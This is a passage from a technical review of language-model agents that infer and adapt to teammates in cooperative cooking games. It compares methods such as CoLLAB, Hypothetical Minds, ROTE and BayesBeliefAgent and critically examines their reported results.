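Wallace and colleagues kept the list of types and the prepared responses but used a language model, GPT-5, to choose between them. They trained five partners for Overcooked. The default partner received only the ordinary reward. Three others received extra reward for putting onions in pots, picking up plates or delivering soup, and the fifth received a mixture. They then trained a best response to each partner.

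Their basic agent, CoLLAB, handles a new game as follows:

1. For the first 20 of the 400 steps, it plays the best response to the default partner. Meanwhile, ordinary code collects statistics about the partner, such as how long it stands near the plates and how often it uses the pots.
2. The code turns the most informative statistics into a short description in English.
3. GPT-5 compares this description with a written rubric, which gives the mean and standard deviation of each statistic for each type, and picks a type.
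4. The agent switches to the best response to that type and follows it until the end of the game.

Wallace and colleagues allow only one switch because repeated switching could make play unstable. The agent therefore cannot correct its belief after step 20, and a wrong label affects the remaining 380 steps.

To decide which statistics belong in the rubric, they calculate the mutual information between each statistic f and the type τ:

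I(f; τ) = Σ p(f, τ) log [ p(f, τ) / (p(f) p(τ)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of a value of the statistic and a type. If the statistic and the type are unrelated, p(f, τ) equals p(f) p(τ), so every logarithm is zero and the statistic is useless for telling types apart. Suppose two types are equally common, and 90% of partners of one type and 10% of the other linger by the plates. With logarithms to base 2, knowing whether a partner lingers there provides 0.53 bits of information about its type, about half of the one bit needed to identify the type with certainty. In the actual kitchens, time spent at the serving window or plate pile was informative, while handovers and blocked moves were less so. The rubric usually keeps no more than 20 statistics.

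Some types have overlapping statistics, especially the plate-focused and mixed ones. An extended agent, ReCoLLAB, therefore adds examples to GPT-5's prompt. Wallace and colleagues recorded ten games with each type in each layout and described each game's opening in the same way. ReCoLLAB finds the five descriptions most similar to the current one and includes them with the rubric.

The table gives the share of partners that each method classified correctly, followed by the team's return. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Logistic regression is a simple classifier that uses the same statistics as the rubric.

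| Method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoLLAB | 0.66 / 103.2 | 0.39 / 149.6 | 0.35 / 66.4 |
| ReCoLLAB | 0.92 / 120.8 | 0.77 / 181.6 | 0.96 / 146.4 |
| Logistic regression | 0.96 / 129.6 | 0.69 / 200.8 | 0.81 / 140.0 |
| PLASTIC | 0.81 / 119.2 | 0.69 / 200.8 | 0.58 / 133.6 |
| Default response all game | – / 45.6 | – / 189.6 | – / 44.0 |
| Type known from the start | – / 188.0 | – / 272.0 | – / 188.0 |

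GPT-5 performed poorly with the rubric alone. In Coordination Ring, CoLLAB's return was lower than the 86.4 points scored by an agent that chose one of the five responses at random at every step. The retrieved examples made a large difference, but varying their number between one and ten had little effect.

Even with examples, the language model showed no clear advantage. Logistic regression had the highest return in Cramped Room and tied with PLASTIC for the highest in Asymmetric Advantages. ReCoLLAB led by about six points in Coordination Ring, but the returns there had standard deviations of around 40 over five runs, so the lead is weak evidence that it performs better.

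In Asymmetric Advantages, ReCoLLAB classified more partners correctly than logistic regression but scored 19 points lower. It also scored slightly lower than an agent that played the default response all game. This may be because some mistakes lower the score more than others. For example, confusing two types hardly matters if the same response works for both.

In Cramped Room, an agent using logistic regression classified 96% of partners correctly but scored 58 points less than an agent that knew the type from the start. The opening window used for classification is only 5% of the game, so lost time can't directly account for a gap this large. Wallace and colleagues found that windows longer than 20 steps reduced returns in Coordination Ring, and they suggest that a period of poor cooperation can be hard to break out of. With a window of five steps, however, classification was close to guessing.

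When the types are known in advance and labelled games are available, these results give little reason to prefer a language model to a classifier that needs far less compute. GPT-5 does give a written reason for its choice, and it might recognise a new type from a description in words, but the agent would still need a trained response to that type. The experiment doesn't test whether GPT-5 can recognise new types or how the agent would cope with an unseen partner, because the test partners were the same five policies the best responses had trained with.

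### Writing hypotheses and scoring their predictions

A language model can also describe a partner whose type is not on a predefined list. In *Hypothetical Minds*, Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) built an early agent that does this, also called Hypothetical Minds, using a November 2023 version of GPT-4. The agent keeps several written hypotheses about the partner's strategy and tests them against what the partner does next.

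Hypothetical Minds keeps a numerical score for each hypothesis outside the language model, rather than relying on the model's own confidence to decide which one to believe. Later evidence suggests that this confidence may be a poor guide. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examined how language models reason about an opponent over repeated rounds of a game. The models revised their hypotheses, but they became more confident over time whether or not they were right, and sometimes abandoned a correct belief.

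In the agent's kitchen, a round of testing follows each delivery of soup. Ordinary code labels what the partner did, for example "Teammate picked up a dish". A separate query asks the language model whether each hypothesis predicted this correctly. The agent then updates the score V of each hypothesis:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and α, set to 0.3, controls how much the latest result counts. This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists originally used to model how animals learn from rewards. The language model then writes a new hypothesis, with the best earlier ones in the prompt so that it can refine them. Finally, it predicts the partner's next action under each of the leading hypotheses, for use in the next test.

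Once a hypothesis's score reaches 0.7, the agent treats it as validated, bases its plans on it and stops writing new hypotheses. The score starts at zero and rises to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76 with successive correct predictions, so a new hypothesis needs four in a row. The agent tests hypotheses only after deliveries, so the fourth success can't come before the fifth soup. Until a hypothesis is validated, the agent normally relies on its newest one. After validation, a single wrong prediction lowers a score of 0.76 to 0.23, and the agent resumes its search for a better hypothesis.

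This helps the agent notice quickly that a partner has changed, but it also makes the agent too ready to discard a good description of a somewhat irregular partner. Over many tests, a hypothesis that is right with probability p has an average score of 2p − 1, so it has to be right 85% of the time for its average to reach the threshold.

Cross and colleagues present the procedure as an approximation to Bayesian inference, with the language model's general knowledge as the prior. However, every correct prediction earns the same reward, whereas under Bayes' rule a hypothesis gains more from predicting an action that was unlikely under the other hypotheses. "My teammate fetches tomatoes" could therefore score very well without helping the agent decide who should fetch the dish.

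They tested the agent in Collaborative Cooking, a kitchen from the Melting Pot collection of multi-agent games, where two cooks make tomato soup on separate sides of a divided room. Each side is better suited to some of the work, but either cook can complete a soup alone. The table gives average rewards over five games with each of three partners. PlanReAct and Reflexion use the same language model without the hypotheses. PlanReAct makes a high-level plan first, and Reflexion reviews whether its last plan worked. PPO is an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

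| Partner | Hypothetical Minds | PlanReAct | Reflexion | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled | 628.3 | 402.9 | 292.6 | 244.0 |
| Partly trained | 498.8 | 455.6 | 402.9 | 86.0 |
| Never moves | 426.8 | 292.6 | 398.1 | 0.0 |

The trained agent had learned to specialise and scored nothing when its partner did no work. Hypothetical Minds had the highest average with every partner, but only its lead with the skilled partner was large compared with the variation between games. With the partly trained partner, it led PlanReAct by 43 points, and the standard errors of the two averages were 78 and 56.

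It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from understanding the partner and how much from making fewer mistakes about the kitchen. For the cooking game, Cross and colleagues gave Hypothetical Minds a review step like Reflexion's, which stopped it from repeating failed plans. The agent therefore combined high-level planning, reviewing and hypotheses, while each rival lacked at least two of these.

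Cross and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately in a competitive game based on rock, paper, scissors. Scoring the hypotheses improved the agent's results, and refining them helped further, particularly against an opponent that always countered the agent's previous choice. This is good evidence that the method works when one sentence can describe the other player almost completely. A player in a cooking game can behave in many more ways, so a correct sentence about them may not be enough to predict their next action.

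Hypothetical Minds also needs many queries to test several hypotheses. With the standard setting of five retained hypotheses, it uses eight queries per round before it validates a hypothesis and two per round afterwards. Goel and colleagues later reimplemented it as a baseline with up to four queries per planning step. Their agent keeps probabilities over the partner's current skill.

### Writing the partner as a program

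An agent that describes its partner in a sentence, such as "the partner moves back and forth along the wall", has to query the language model again for each prediction, and the answer may vary. A program removes this ambiguity because anyone can run it on a new situation and see what it predicts. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents ROTE, a method that prompts a language model to write such programs from a short record of behaviour. These programs describe the other player, whereas some agents covered later store their own policy as code.

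ROTE first gives the language model the partner's observations and actions and requests a short Python program that would behave in the same way. It repeats the request until it has up to 30 candidates. Each program λ then receives a weight according to Bayes' rule:

P(λ | history) ∝ P(λ) × Π P(actionₜ | observationₜ, λ)

The prior P(λ) is the probability that the language model assigned to the program's text when generating it. The remaining factors, one for each step so far, measure how well the program reproduces the partner's actions. Requiring an exact match would rule out every program that made a single mistake, so Jha and colleagues add a noise model in which the predicted action has probability 1 − ε and the other actions share ε equally.

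Suppose there are six possible actions and ε is 0.1. Each correct prediction then multiplies a program's likelihood by 0.9, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.02. If one program matches 18 of the partner's 20 actions and another matches 15, the first program's likelihood is 45³, or about 91,000, times higher. The second program could outweigh it only if its prior were higher by more than that factor. ROTE predicts the next action by running the programs and adding up their weighted votes. It can also drop programs that fit very badly and add new ones.

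Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in Construction, a grid world where a player can move around and carry coloured blocks, and in Partnr, a simulator of household chores. In Construction, ROTE used 20 observed steps to predict about ten more. The table compares its accuracy with that of prompting a language model directly for the next action and that of AutoToM, which uses a language model to propose goals and beliefs and then applies inverse planning. Each figure is the method's best result across three small language models.

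| Behaviour to predict | ROTE | Direct prompting | AutoToM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scripted players in Construction | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| People in Construction | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Language-model agents in Partnr (next tool only) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

ROTE was clearly the most accurate of the three in each case. Random guessing among Construction's six actions would score about 0.17. When predicting people, the two alternatives did about that well, while ROTE was right about a third of the time, roughly twice as often as chance.

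ROTE was slower than direct prompting for a single prediction because it had to write and test the programs first, but it could then rerun them without another query. Jha and colleagues report that its computing time therefore grew orders of magnitude more slowly with the number of predictions. The programs also transferred to a new map without rewriting. They were less accurate there than on the original map but still more accurate than the alternatives. Both properties would be useful to an agent that has to plan many steps ahead.

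### Do partners follow simple routines?

ROTE's prompt tells the language model to assume that the player follows a deterministic routine with a few internal states, such as "walk left until you reach a wall, then walk right". It gives this instruction even when the player is doing something more complicated. The noise model then treats every departure from the routine as a random slip.

The scripted players in Construction fit this assumption because Jha and colleagues wrote them as exactly this kind of routine. The human data also suit it, since the ten participants acted out their own interpretations of the same ten scripts rather than choosing what to do. Accuracy still fell from 0.52 with the scripted players to 0.33 with the human participants, so even people following instructions are much less regular than programs.

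Another 25 people tried to predict this human play, and ROTE's overall accuracy was similar to theirs. ROTE did better on some repetitive patterns, such as going up when possible and otherwise down. People were better at predicting play with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Cooking is mostly play with a goal, so people would probably predict a kitchen partner better than ROTE would.

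Jha and colleagues also varied how strictly the programs had to follow a routine. A strict format made little difference for scripted players. In Partnr, where the agents pursue goals and can't see the whole house, it reduced accuracy from 0.54 to 0.44 with the language model used for the main results. The researchers conclude that rigid routines suit such agents badly, but the evidence is less consistent than this suggests. With Llama-3.1-8B, the strict format scored higher than the loose one (0.51 compared with 0.44), although the margins of error were large.

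Some of the errors occurred because the language model misinterpreted the behaviour. For example, it summarised a patrolling player as exploring at random. One of the sample programs also chose its movements at random, although the prompt asked for deterministic code. Reweighting the candidates does not help if none of them contains the right idea.

Code can represent richer behaviour when that behaviour has already been described in words. *PopGen* (2026) compares two ways of creating practice partners from written descriptions. A language model writes either the partner's program or a reward function for training a neural network. The programs followed the descriptions more closely, with an average score of 0.66 compared with 0.43 for the neural networks, and agents that practised with the programs did better with new partners in all four test environments. ROTE has a harder task because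 it must work out the description from behaviour.

A program can also allow several actions instead of choosing one. In *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms* (2026), pairs of people had to coordinate their choice of parking spaces, and a language model wrote programs for the strategies they developed. Each program returned a set of acceptable spaces for each player, since some strategies allowed more than one. The best-fitting programs had an average consistency with the players' behaviour of 0.40 in the first block of the experiment and 0.68 in the second. The researchers chose these programs for their fit to that same behaviour, so the scores don't show how well the programs would predict new choices.

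### Fixed lists and open-ended descriptions

A fixed list of types limits what the agent can believe about its partner, but the designer can prepare a response to each type in advance. CoLLAB and PLASTIC–Policy already have a policy for whichever type they choose, so they need no further planning. An open-ended description can fit a partner whom nobody anticipated, but the agent then has to work out a response during the game, which Hypothetical Minds does by prompting the language model. Jha and colleagues tested only ROTE's predictions, so their results don't show whether a team would score more points with it.

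In principle, a planner could use ROTE's programs as simulated partners and test its actions against them. PLASTIC–Model already does this with decision trees, which are simple programs that it learns from 50,000 steps of each earlier teammate's play. ROTE needs only about 20 steps because the language model supplies much of the structure. However, Barrett and colleagues warn that a plan based on imperfect teammate models can be arbitrarily bad. A program that predicts two out of three human actions wrongly could easily cause a planner to choose bad actions.

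Barrett and colleagues also tried a compromise between a fixed list and a completely new description. In the predator game, PLASTIC–Model watched its new teammates for 100 steps and combined these observations with its records of 28 earlier types to build an additional model. Adding this model to the list produced significantly more captures than using the list alone. A model built only from the 100 new steps did worse than copying the teammates' behaviour, so the agent still needed its experience of earlier partners to model the new ones.

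## Deciding when a new inference should change the plan

A good partner model helps only if the agent acts on it in time. Agents that plan in skills often react too late because they usually follow a chosen skill to the end. When Goel and colleagues adapted ProAgent for the Burrito game, for example, they had the language model pick a new skill only when the current one finished, became impossible or reached a time limit, normally 30 steps. Until then, the agent carried on with its current skill even if its partner changed course.

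Suppose the partner in the one-pot kitchen seems to be fetching the third onion, so the agent sets off for a dish. When the agent is halfway there, the partner turns towards the dishes too. The agent now correctly expects the partner to pick up a dish, but its own skill is still "pick up dish", so both cooks end up holding dishes.

The agent can fail in this way because it never reconsidered its skill, or because it reconsidered and still chose badly. Interrupting the skill helps only with the first problem, and there is good evidence that language models also have the second.

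### Literal and functional theory of mind

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that agent. People who can predict what others will do usually use those predictions when deciding how to act, so psychologists can often test prediction alone. Riemer and colleagues argue that testing prediction alone doesn't work for language models.

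They measure literal theory of mind by how often the model predicts the partner's action correctly. For functional theory of mind they use regret, the reward that the agent misses by not playing the best response to this particular partner:

regret = Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here r*ₜ is the reward at step t from the best response, and rₜ is the reward the agent actually received.

The simplest test was 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win added 1 point and a loss subtracted 1, so an agent choosing at random would average 1 point of regret per round. The table compares three language models with a simple program that learns the value of each move by trial and error. The middle column gives the regret of a player that always made the best reply to the model's predictions.

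| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Llama-2 predicted the opponent almost perfectly but played little better than chance. Mixtral did better, though its regret was still about ten times what it would have been had it made full use of its predictions. Mixtral showed a similar gap in Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, so competition isn't the whole explanation.

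The models predicted the opponent's moves and chose their own in separate queries, so a model might not have used its prediction when choosing. To test this, Riemer and colleagues put the opponent's actual next move in the prompt of a newer model, Llama-3 70B, along with the payoffs. Its regret in rock, paper, scissors was 0.238, almost three times that of the learning program, which had to discover everything for itself. Telling the model to maximise its reward reduced the regret to 0.153.

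By contrast, DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, played better than it could have by acting on its predictions. However, its regret rose to 0.906 when the opponent's moves depended on the model's own earlier moves, compared with 0.224 for the learning program. Kitchen partners also react to what the agent does, so this is the more relevant case.

These models are now old, but newer ones can also fail to use information they contain. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, calls this the "knowing-doing gap". Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested three openly available models for it. In one set of games, each model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent with a fixed strategy. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the model's estimate of that strategy from its internal activations,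 then calculated the best reply to that estimate. This reply would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over random play.

Stating the estimate in the prompt changed the models' choices considerably but didn't reliably raise their payoffs. However, the models had to answer with a single letter, and might have used the information better if allowed to reason first. Sobotka and colleagues also found that the models' internal estimates responded less to new evidence as a game went on, which would be a particular problem with a partner who changes course late.

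*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4, on household tasks for teams with private information and a limited number of messages. No model solved any of the hard tasks in all three attempts, but on average the models correctly answered 45.0% of questions about their partners' knowledge. Comparing these figures exaggerates the gap between solving tasks and answering questions, because the first counts only tasks solved in all three attempts, while the second is an average over single attempts. The average task success rate on single attempts was about 5%.

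Juneja and colleagues generated the hard tasks mostly from examples that current models had failed. On their standard tasks, only two of the seven models did better at answering questions than at acting. Gemini-Pro completed 39.2% of those tasks but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly. The gap between answering and acting therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and the task.

### When to interrupt a skill

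Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) proved a general result about interrupting skills, which they call options. Let Q(s, o) be the total reward the agent can expect if it is in state s and continues with skill o until it ends. Let V(s) be what it can expect if it drops the skill and chooses again. Their rule is to interrupt whenever

Q(s, o) < V(s)

An agent that follows this rule never does worse on average than one that finishes every skill, and it does strictly better from any state where an interruption may follow. In one example, an agent crosses a map by walking from landmark to landmark. It needs 600 steps if it visits each landmark exactly, but 474 if it can turn towards the next one early. The shortest possible route takes 425.

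In the kitchen, the agent should therefore drop "pick up dish" as soon as fetching the onion is worth more. But both values depend on what the partner will do next. The proof assumes that the agent has accurate values for an environment that behaves consistently, and an agent that has just met its partner lacks them.

The rule also ignores the drawbacks of changing plans. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the computation and delay that planning adds for language-model agents, and for the instability that comes from changing plans too often. An agent that keeps switching between the onion and the dish might fetch neither. In tests with Llama-3.3-70B in a Minecraft-like survival game and a search task, planning at intermediate intervals worked better than planning at every step or never planning. These tests had no partners, and the games paused while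 the model ran, so the delay did not affect play.

Many agents replan when something fails. The baseline agent in *Ego2World* (2026), which turns cooking videos into simulated kitchens, replans when a skill fails or when it has gone too long without seeing an object it needs. Neither condition would help the cook on the way to an unnecessary dish, because the dish is where the cook expects it to be and picking it up will succeed.

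The partner's behaviour can provide an earlier signal. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* describes ConvCPD, a method for teammates who switch between known types. It turns the likelihood of each type over time into something like an image, and a neural network looks for the point where the pattern changes. Goel and colleagues' BayesBeliefAgent applies a similar idea to skills, which change much more often than types.

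### How BayesBeliefAgent works

In BayesBeliefAgent, a small conventional program, not the language model, infers the partner's intent by inverse planning. The language model uses the result to choose the agent's own skill. The program tracks six broad roles: preparing meat or mushrooms, preparing rice, handling plates, assembling burritos, serving, and passing objects.

To calculate the prior, the program counts how often the partner has completed each role so far in the game, adds one to every count and divides by the new total. If the partner has completed four tasks, three of them rice and one serving, the prior is 4/10 for rice, 2/10 for serving and 1/10 for each of the other four roles. Adding one keeps the prior above zero for roles the partner hasn't tried yet.

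The agent uses its own controller, the program that turns its skills into moves, to estimate the likelihood of each new action by the partner. It calculates how probable the move would be if the agent were in the partner's place and carrying out that role. This requires no data about the partner, but it assumes that the partner moves in much the same way as the agent. A person who takes an unusual route to the rice could be mistaken for someone who has given up on rice. The agent also ignores steps on which the partner stands still, so hesitation doesn't affect its inference.

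The program updates its belief after each step. When the partner visibly completes a task, it also updates its counts and starts again from the new prior.

Before each update, BayesBeliefAgent checks whether the partner's behaviour contradicts its current best guess. To see why the order matters, suppose the agent gives "fetch onion" a probability of 0.8 and "fetch dish" 0.2, so it is going to get a dish itself. The partner then takes a step with a likelihood of 0.1 if it is fetching an onion and 0.7 if it is fetching a dish. By Bayes' rule, the new belief is 0.36 for the onion and 0.64 for the dish.

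The step had a likelihood of only 0.1 under the old guess, which signals that the agent should replan. If the agent updated its belief before checking this likelihood, its best guess would already be "fetch dish". The step has a likelihood of 0.7 under that guess, so the agent would see no reason to replan and would keep walking towards the dishes.

A surprising step is not enough on its own. BayesBeliefAgent interrupts its skill only if all of these conditions also hold:

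- The best guess has stayed the same for at least three updates.
- Its probability was at least 0.65 before the surprising step.
- The agent is in the middle of a skill.
- At least six steps have passed since the last interruption.

The first two conditions prevent the agent from reacting when it had not already settled on a view of the partner. In the example, the new guess has a probability of 0.64, so another surprise on the next step could not cause an interruption even without the six-step pause.

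After an interruption, the language model receives the new probabilities and a list of currently possible skills. If the belief is reasonably certain, the prompt also suggests roles that would complement the partner's. Otherwise, it advises the model to act on what the kitchen needs.

The paper is inconsistent about what counts as a surprise. The text describes a test of the newest action, but the formula multiplies the likelihoods of several recent actions, and the algorithm in the appendix does the same for up to ten steps. The difference matters because the threshold is 0.04. An action with a likelihood of 0.1 would not trigger replanning on its own, but if it followed three actions with likelihoods of 0.7 each, the product would be 0.7³ × 0.1, or about 0.034, and the agent would replan.

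However, ten ordinary steps with a likelihood of 0.7 each multiply to about 0.028, so the formula would also treat a long walk in the expected direction as a contradiction. BayesBeliefAgent interrupted itself only a few times per game in most tests, so either ordinary steps had higher likelihoods than this or the code doesn't quite follow the formula. Comparing the best guess with the next most likely role would avoid the problem, since a long walk towards the onions fits "fetch onion" better than any other role.

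The test also ignores the agent's own skill. It can interrupt a skill that still fits what the partner is doing, and the language model may then choose the same skill again, wasting a query. It can also miss an opportunity that arises while the partner is behaving as expected. By the standard of Sutton and colleagues, the contradiction test is a rough substitute for comparing the value of continuing with the value of switching.

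### Measuring the belief-action gap

Goel and colleagues tested the agent in Burrito with 12 partners trained by reinforcement learning. Four partners had different preferences about logistics (plating and washing), four about cooking (chopping and preparing rice) and four about sourcing (fetching mushrooms and rice). For instance, some logistics partners had received extra reward for washing plates during training, and others a penalty. The tests covered an open kitchen, a ring-shaped kitchen and the Forced Coordination layout, with five random seeds and 2,400 steps per game. The main results use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

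Scores vary a lot between games, so Goel and colleagues also measured the belief-action gap, which is how often the agent identifies the partner's skill correctly but picks or continues a skill that doesn't fit. The paper's abstract gives this as a share of all decisions, while the main text counts only decisions with a correct estimate. A fixed table written in advance determines which roles fit together. If the partner is preparing rice, for example, the agent can prepare meat, handle plates or assemble burritos. The table doesn't account for the state of the kitchen, so preparing more rice counts as a mistake even when several orders need it.

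Each cell of the following table gives the result for BayesBeliefAgent, then the result that the paper's main text attributes to ProAgent.

| Measure | Open | Ring | Forced Coordination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partner's skill identified correctly | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.61 / 0.60 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.20 / 0.41 | 0.28 / 0.38 | 0.42 / 0.47 |
| Fitting skill within three steps of a contradiction | 0.66 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.31 / 0.26 |
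| Same skill as the partner | 0.15 / 0.30 | 0.23 / 0.30 | 0.37 / 0.41 |

In the open kitchen, the two agents modelled the partner equally well, but BayesBeliefAgent's gap was half the other agent's. The improvement was smaller in the ring and very small in Forced Coordination.

The second agent in this comparison, labelled "ProAgent", is probably a BayesBeliefAgent variant that never interrupts its skills. A caption in the appendix describes the same results as that variant's. The appendix also lists how much the gap changed when the researchers switched interruption on, and all seven differences match the "ProAgent" figures exactly. This would explain why the two agents identified the partner's skill equally well, since both would be using the same program to do it. It would also make the comparison more informative, because the two agents would differ only in whether they can interrupt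 a skill.

The size of the effect is still puzzling. With the logistics partners in the open kitchen, the gap fell from 0.43 to 0.17, although the agent interrupted itself only twice per game on average. A skill lasts at most about 30 steps, so an agent makes at least 80 choices in a game of 2,400 steps. Changing two of them would directly reduce the gap by about 3 percentage points, but it fell by 26. An interruption may also improve the agent's choices for some time afterwards, but Goel and colleagues don't show that this happened.

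### Belief as context and belief as trigger

BayesBeliefAgent includes its belief in the language model's prompt and also uses it to decide when to interrupt a skill. Goel and colleagues tested versions with only one of these uses and a version with neither. The table shows the mean reward of each version and of ProAgent.

| Layout and partners | ProAgent | Neither | Prompt only | Trigger only | Both |
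| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open, logistics | 732 | 1080 | 1190 | 1405 | 1533 |
| Open, cooking | 388 | 274 | 263 | 305 | 337 |
| Open, sourcing | 549 | 1015 | 1110 | 1325 | 1420 |
| Ring, logistics | 313 | 212 | 566 | 610 | 663 |
| Ring, cooking | 161 | 215 | 264 | 225 | 231 |
| Ring, sourcing | 271 | 607 | 439 | 475 | 506 |

In five of these six settings, the version that used the belief only as a trigger scored higher than the version that only put it in the prompt. This fits the finding of Sobotka and colleagues that stating a belief in the prompt doesn't reliably improve play. In Forced Coordination, every version averaged less than 20 points, so the differences there mean little.

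Scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 390 to 470 for most versions in the two highest-scoring settings. Goel and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the benefit of adding the trigger to an agent that already had the belief in its prompt. The increase in reward was clearly above zero only with the logistics and sourcing partners in the open kitchen, at 343 and 310 points. The belief-action gap shrank more consistently, with an interval that excluded zero in five of the seven comparisons. In the ring, the agent scored 33 points less with the trigger when paired with the cooking partners. With the sourcing partners, the version without any belief had the highest average, though its standard deviation was 582.

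Goel and colleagues write that BayesBeliefAgent outperforms ProAgent and Hypothetical Minds in every layout, which is true of the averages across partner groups. With the cooking partners in the open kitchen, however, it scored 337, while ProAgent scored 388 and Hypothetical Minds 369. With GPT-5.2 in place of GPT-4o, BayesBeliefAgent scored 395 there and ProAgent 392. The newer model raised BayesBeliefAgent's reward in three of the six open and ring settings and lowered it in the other three, so a stronger language model did not obviously solve the problem. Agents trained by reinforcement learning outperformed all the language-model agents in most settings.

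BayesBeliefAgent keeps much of its lead over ProAgent even without using its beliefs about the partner. With the logistics partners in the open kitchen, it scored 801 points more than ProAgent, and the version that used the belief in neither way scored 348 more. With the sourcing partners, that version's lead was more than half of the full agent's.

The prompts may explain this. The adapted ProAgent had to reason silently and reply with a single action, whereas BayesBeliefAgent had to write down the partner's likely role and intention before its own plan. In the original ProAgent study, letting the model write an analysis and the partner's intent before choosing a skill roughly doubled the score, so Goel and colleagues seem to have tested ProAgent without one of its most useful parts.

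They also paired the agents with one another. BayesBeliefAgent and ProAgent each played as first player with the same four partners (BayesBeliefAgent, ProAgent and two trained agents). In the open kitchen, their average scores were nearly equal, at 1,067 for BayesBeliefAgent and 1,044 for ProAgent. In the ring, BayesBeliefAgent averaged 1,034 and ProAgent 399.

### Comparing triggers

An agent could also avoid outdated plans by replanning often, without judging whether the partner has done anything surprising. Goel and colleagues compared the contradiction test with three such triggers. The first caused the agent to replan every ten steps, and the second whenever the partner completed a skill or was holding a useful object. The third used a separate language model to monitor the partner and decide when to replan. All the agents had the same belief in their prompts. Each cell gives the mean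 reward, followed by the number of replans per game.

| Layout and partners | Contradiction | Every ten steps | Partner's skill or object | Language-model judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open, logistics | 1533 / 2.0 | 1490 / 43.0 | 1510 / 169.0 | 1480 / 119.0 |
| Open, cooking | 337 / 1.8 | 515 / 15.0 | 304 / 50.4 | 403 / 34.0 |
| Open, sourcing | 1420 / 3.0 | 1395 / 51.0 | 1370 / 115.0 | 1400 / 98.0 |
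| Ring, logistics | 663 / 1.6 | 695 / 66.9 | 629 / 107.1 | 721 / 97.1 |
| Ring, cooking | 231 / 7.5 | 218 / 76.3 | 202 / 87.5 | 201 / 110.6 |
| Ring, sourcing | 506 / 9.3 | 416 / 52.8 | 455 / 110.9 | 558 / 103.3 |

The contradiction test had the highest reward in three of the six settings. Average rewards across all six were 794 for the judge, 788 for replanning every ten steps, 782 for the contradiction test and 745 for the trigger based on the partner's skill or object. Scores in this game vary enough that the first three are effectively equal.

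The contradiction test saves queries. The other triggers replanned about 6 to 85 times as often in these settings. The difference in queries between the test and the judge is probably larger than the difference in replanning, because the judge is itself a language model and needs queries to decide whether to replan, whereas the belief program needs none.

However, the paper isn't entirely clear about what counts as a replan. Replanning every ten steps would allow up to 240 replans in a game of 2,400 steps, but the counts for that trigger range from 15 to about 76 in the open and ring kitchens. Perhaps the timer restarts whenever a skill ends.

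The contradiction test also requires someone to choose several settings. Goel and colleagues varied them one at a time with the logistics partners in the open kitchen. Lowering the surprise threshold from 0.04 to 0.02 reduced replans from 2.0 to 0.8 and the reward from 1,533 to 1,450. Raising it to 0.06 led to 5.6 replans and a reward of 1,490. The default value did best in every comparison, but the differences are small compared with the usual variation between games, and the main results also include this kitchen with these partners. The defaults might not be the best choice for other kitchens or partners.

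Like the earlier inverse-planning agents, BayesBeliefAgent depends on a hand-written list, here of roles and skills. Goel and colleagues suggest learning the skills instead.

Goel and colleagues tested only a mild form of the problem they set out to solve. The partners in their experiment switched skills during a game, but each kept the same trained policy and preferences. A person might wash plates for the first half of a game and then decide that the agent should do it. The program's prior would still favour plates, because it counts everything the partner has completed since the start of the game and weights old and new evidence equally. They leave tests with people who change strategy during a game to future work.

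## How deeply to reason about a partner who reasons too

BayesBeliefAgent estimates what its partner is doing, but it doesn't consider what the partner expects it to do. This can cause trouble when the partner is making predictions too. Suppose the pot needs one more onion and both cooks stand equally close to everything. Each expects the other to fetch the onion, so both go for a dish. Going for a dish would be sensible if the other cook simply did the obvious task, but here both cooks are choosing their task by predicting each other.

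### Orders of reasoning

Researchers describe this kind of reasoning by its depth, or order. An order-0 agent responds to the situation, which may include what its partner just did, but ignores the partner's thinking. An order-1 agent assumes that its partner is order 0, predicts the partner's action and chooses the best reply. An order-2 agent assumes that its partner is order 1. Economists call much the same idea "level-k" reasoning.

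Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, study the problem with a simple game in which two players each choose A or B at the same time. They score 5 points each if their choices differ and nothing if they match. If an order-0 player picks A, an order-1 player expects A and picks B, and an order-2 player expects B and picks A. Two order-1 players therefore both pick B and score nothing, while an order-0 and an order-2 player both pick A and also score nothing. An agent succeeds only with a partner one order above or below its own, and Mu and colleagues call such pairs aligned.

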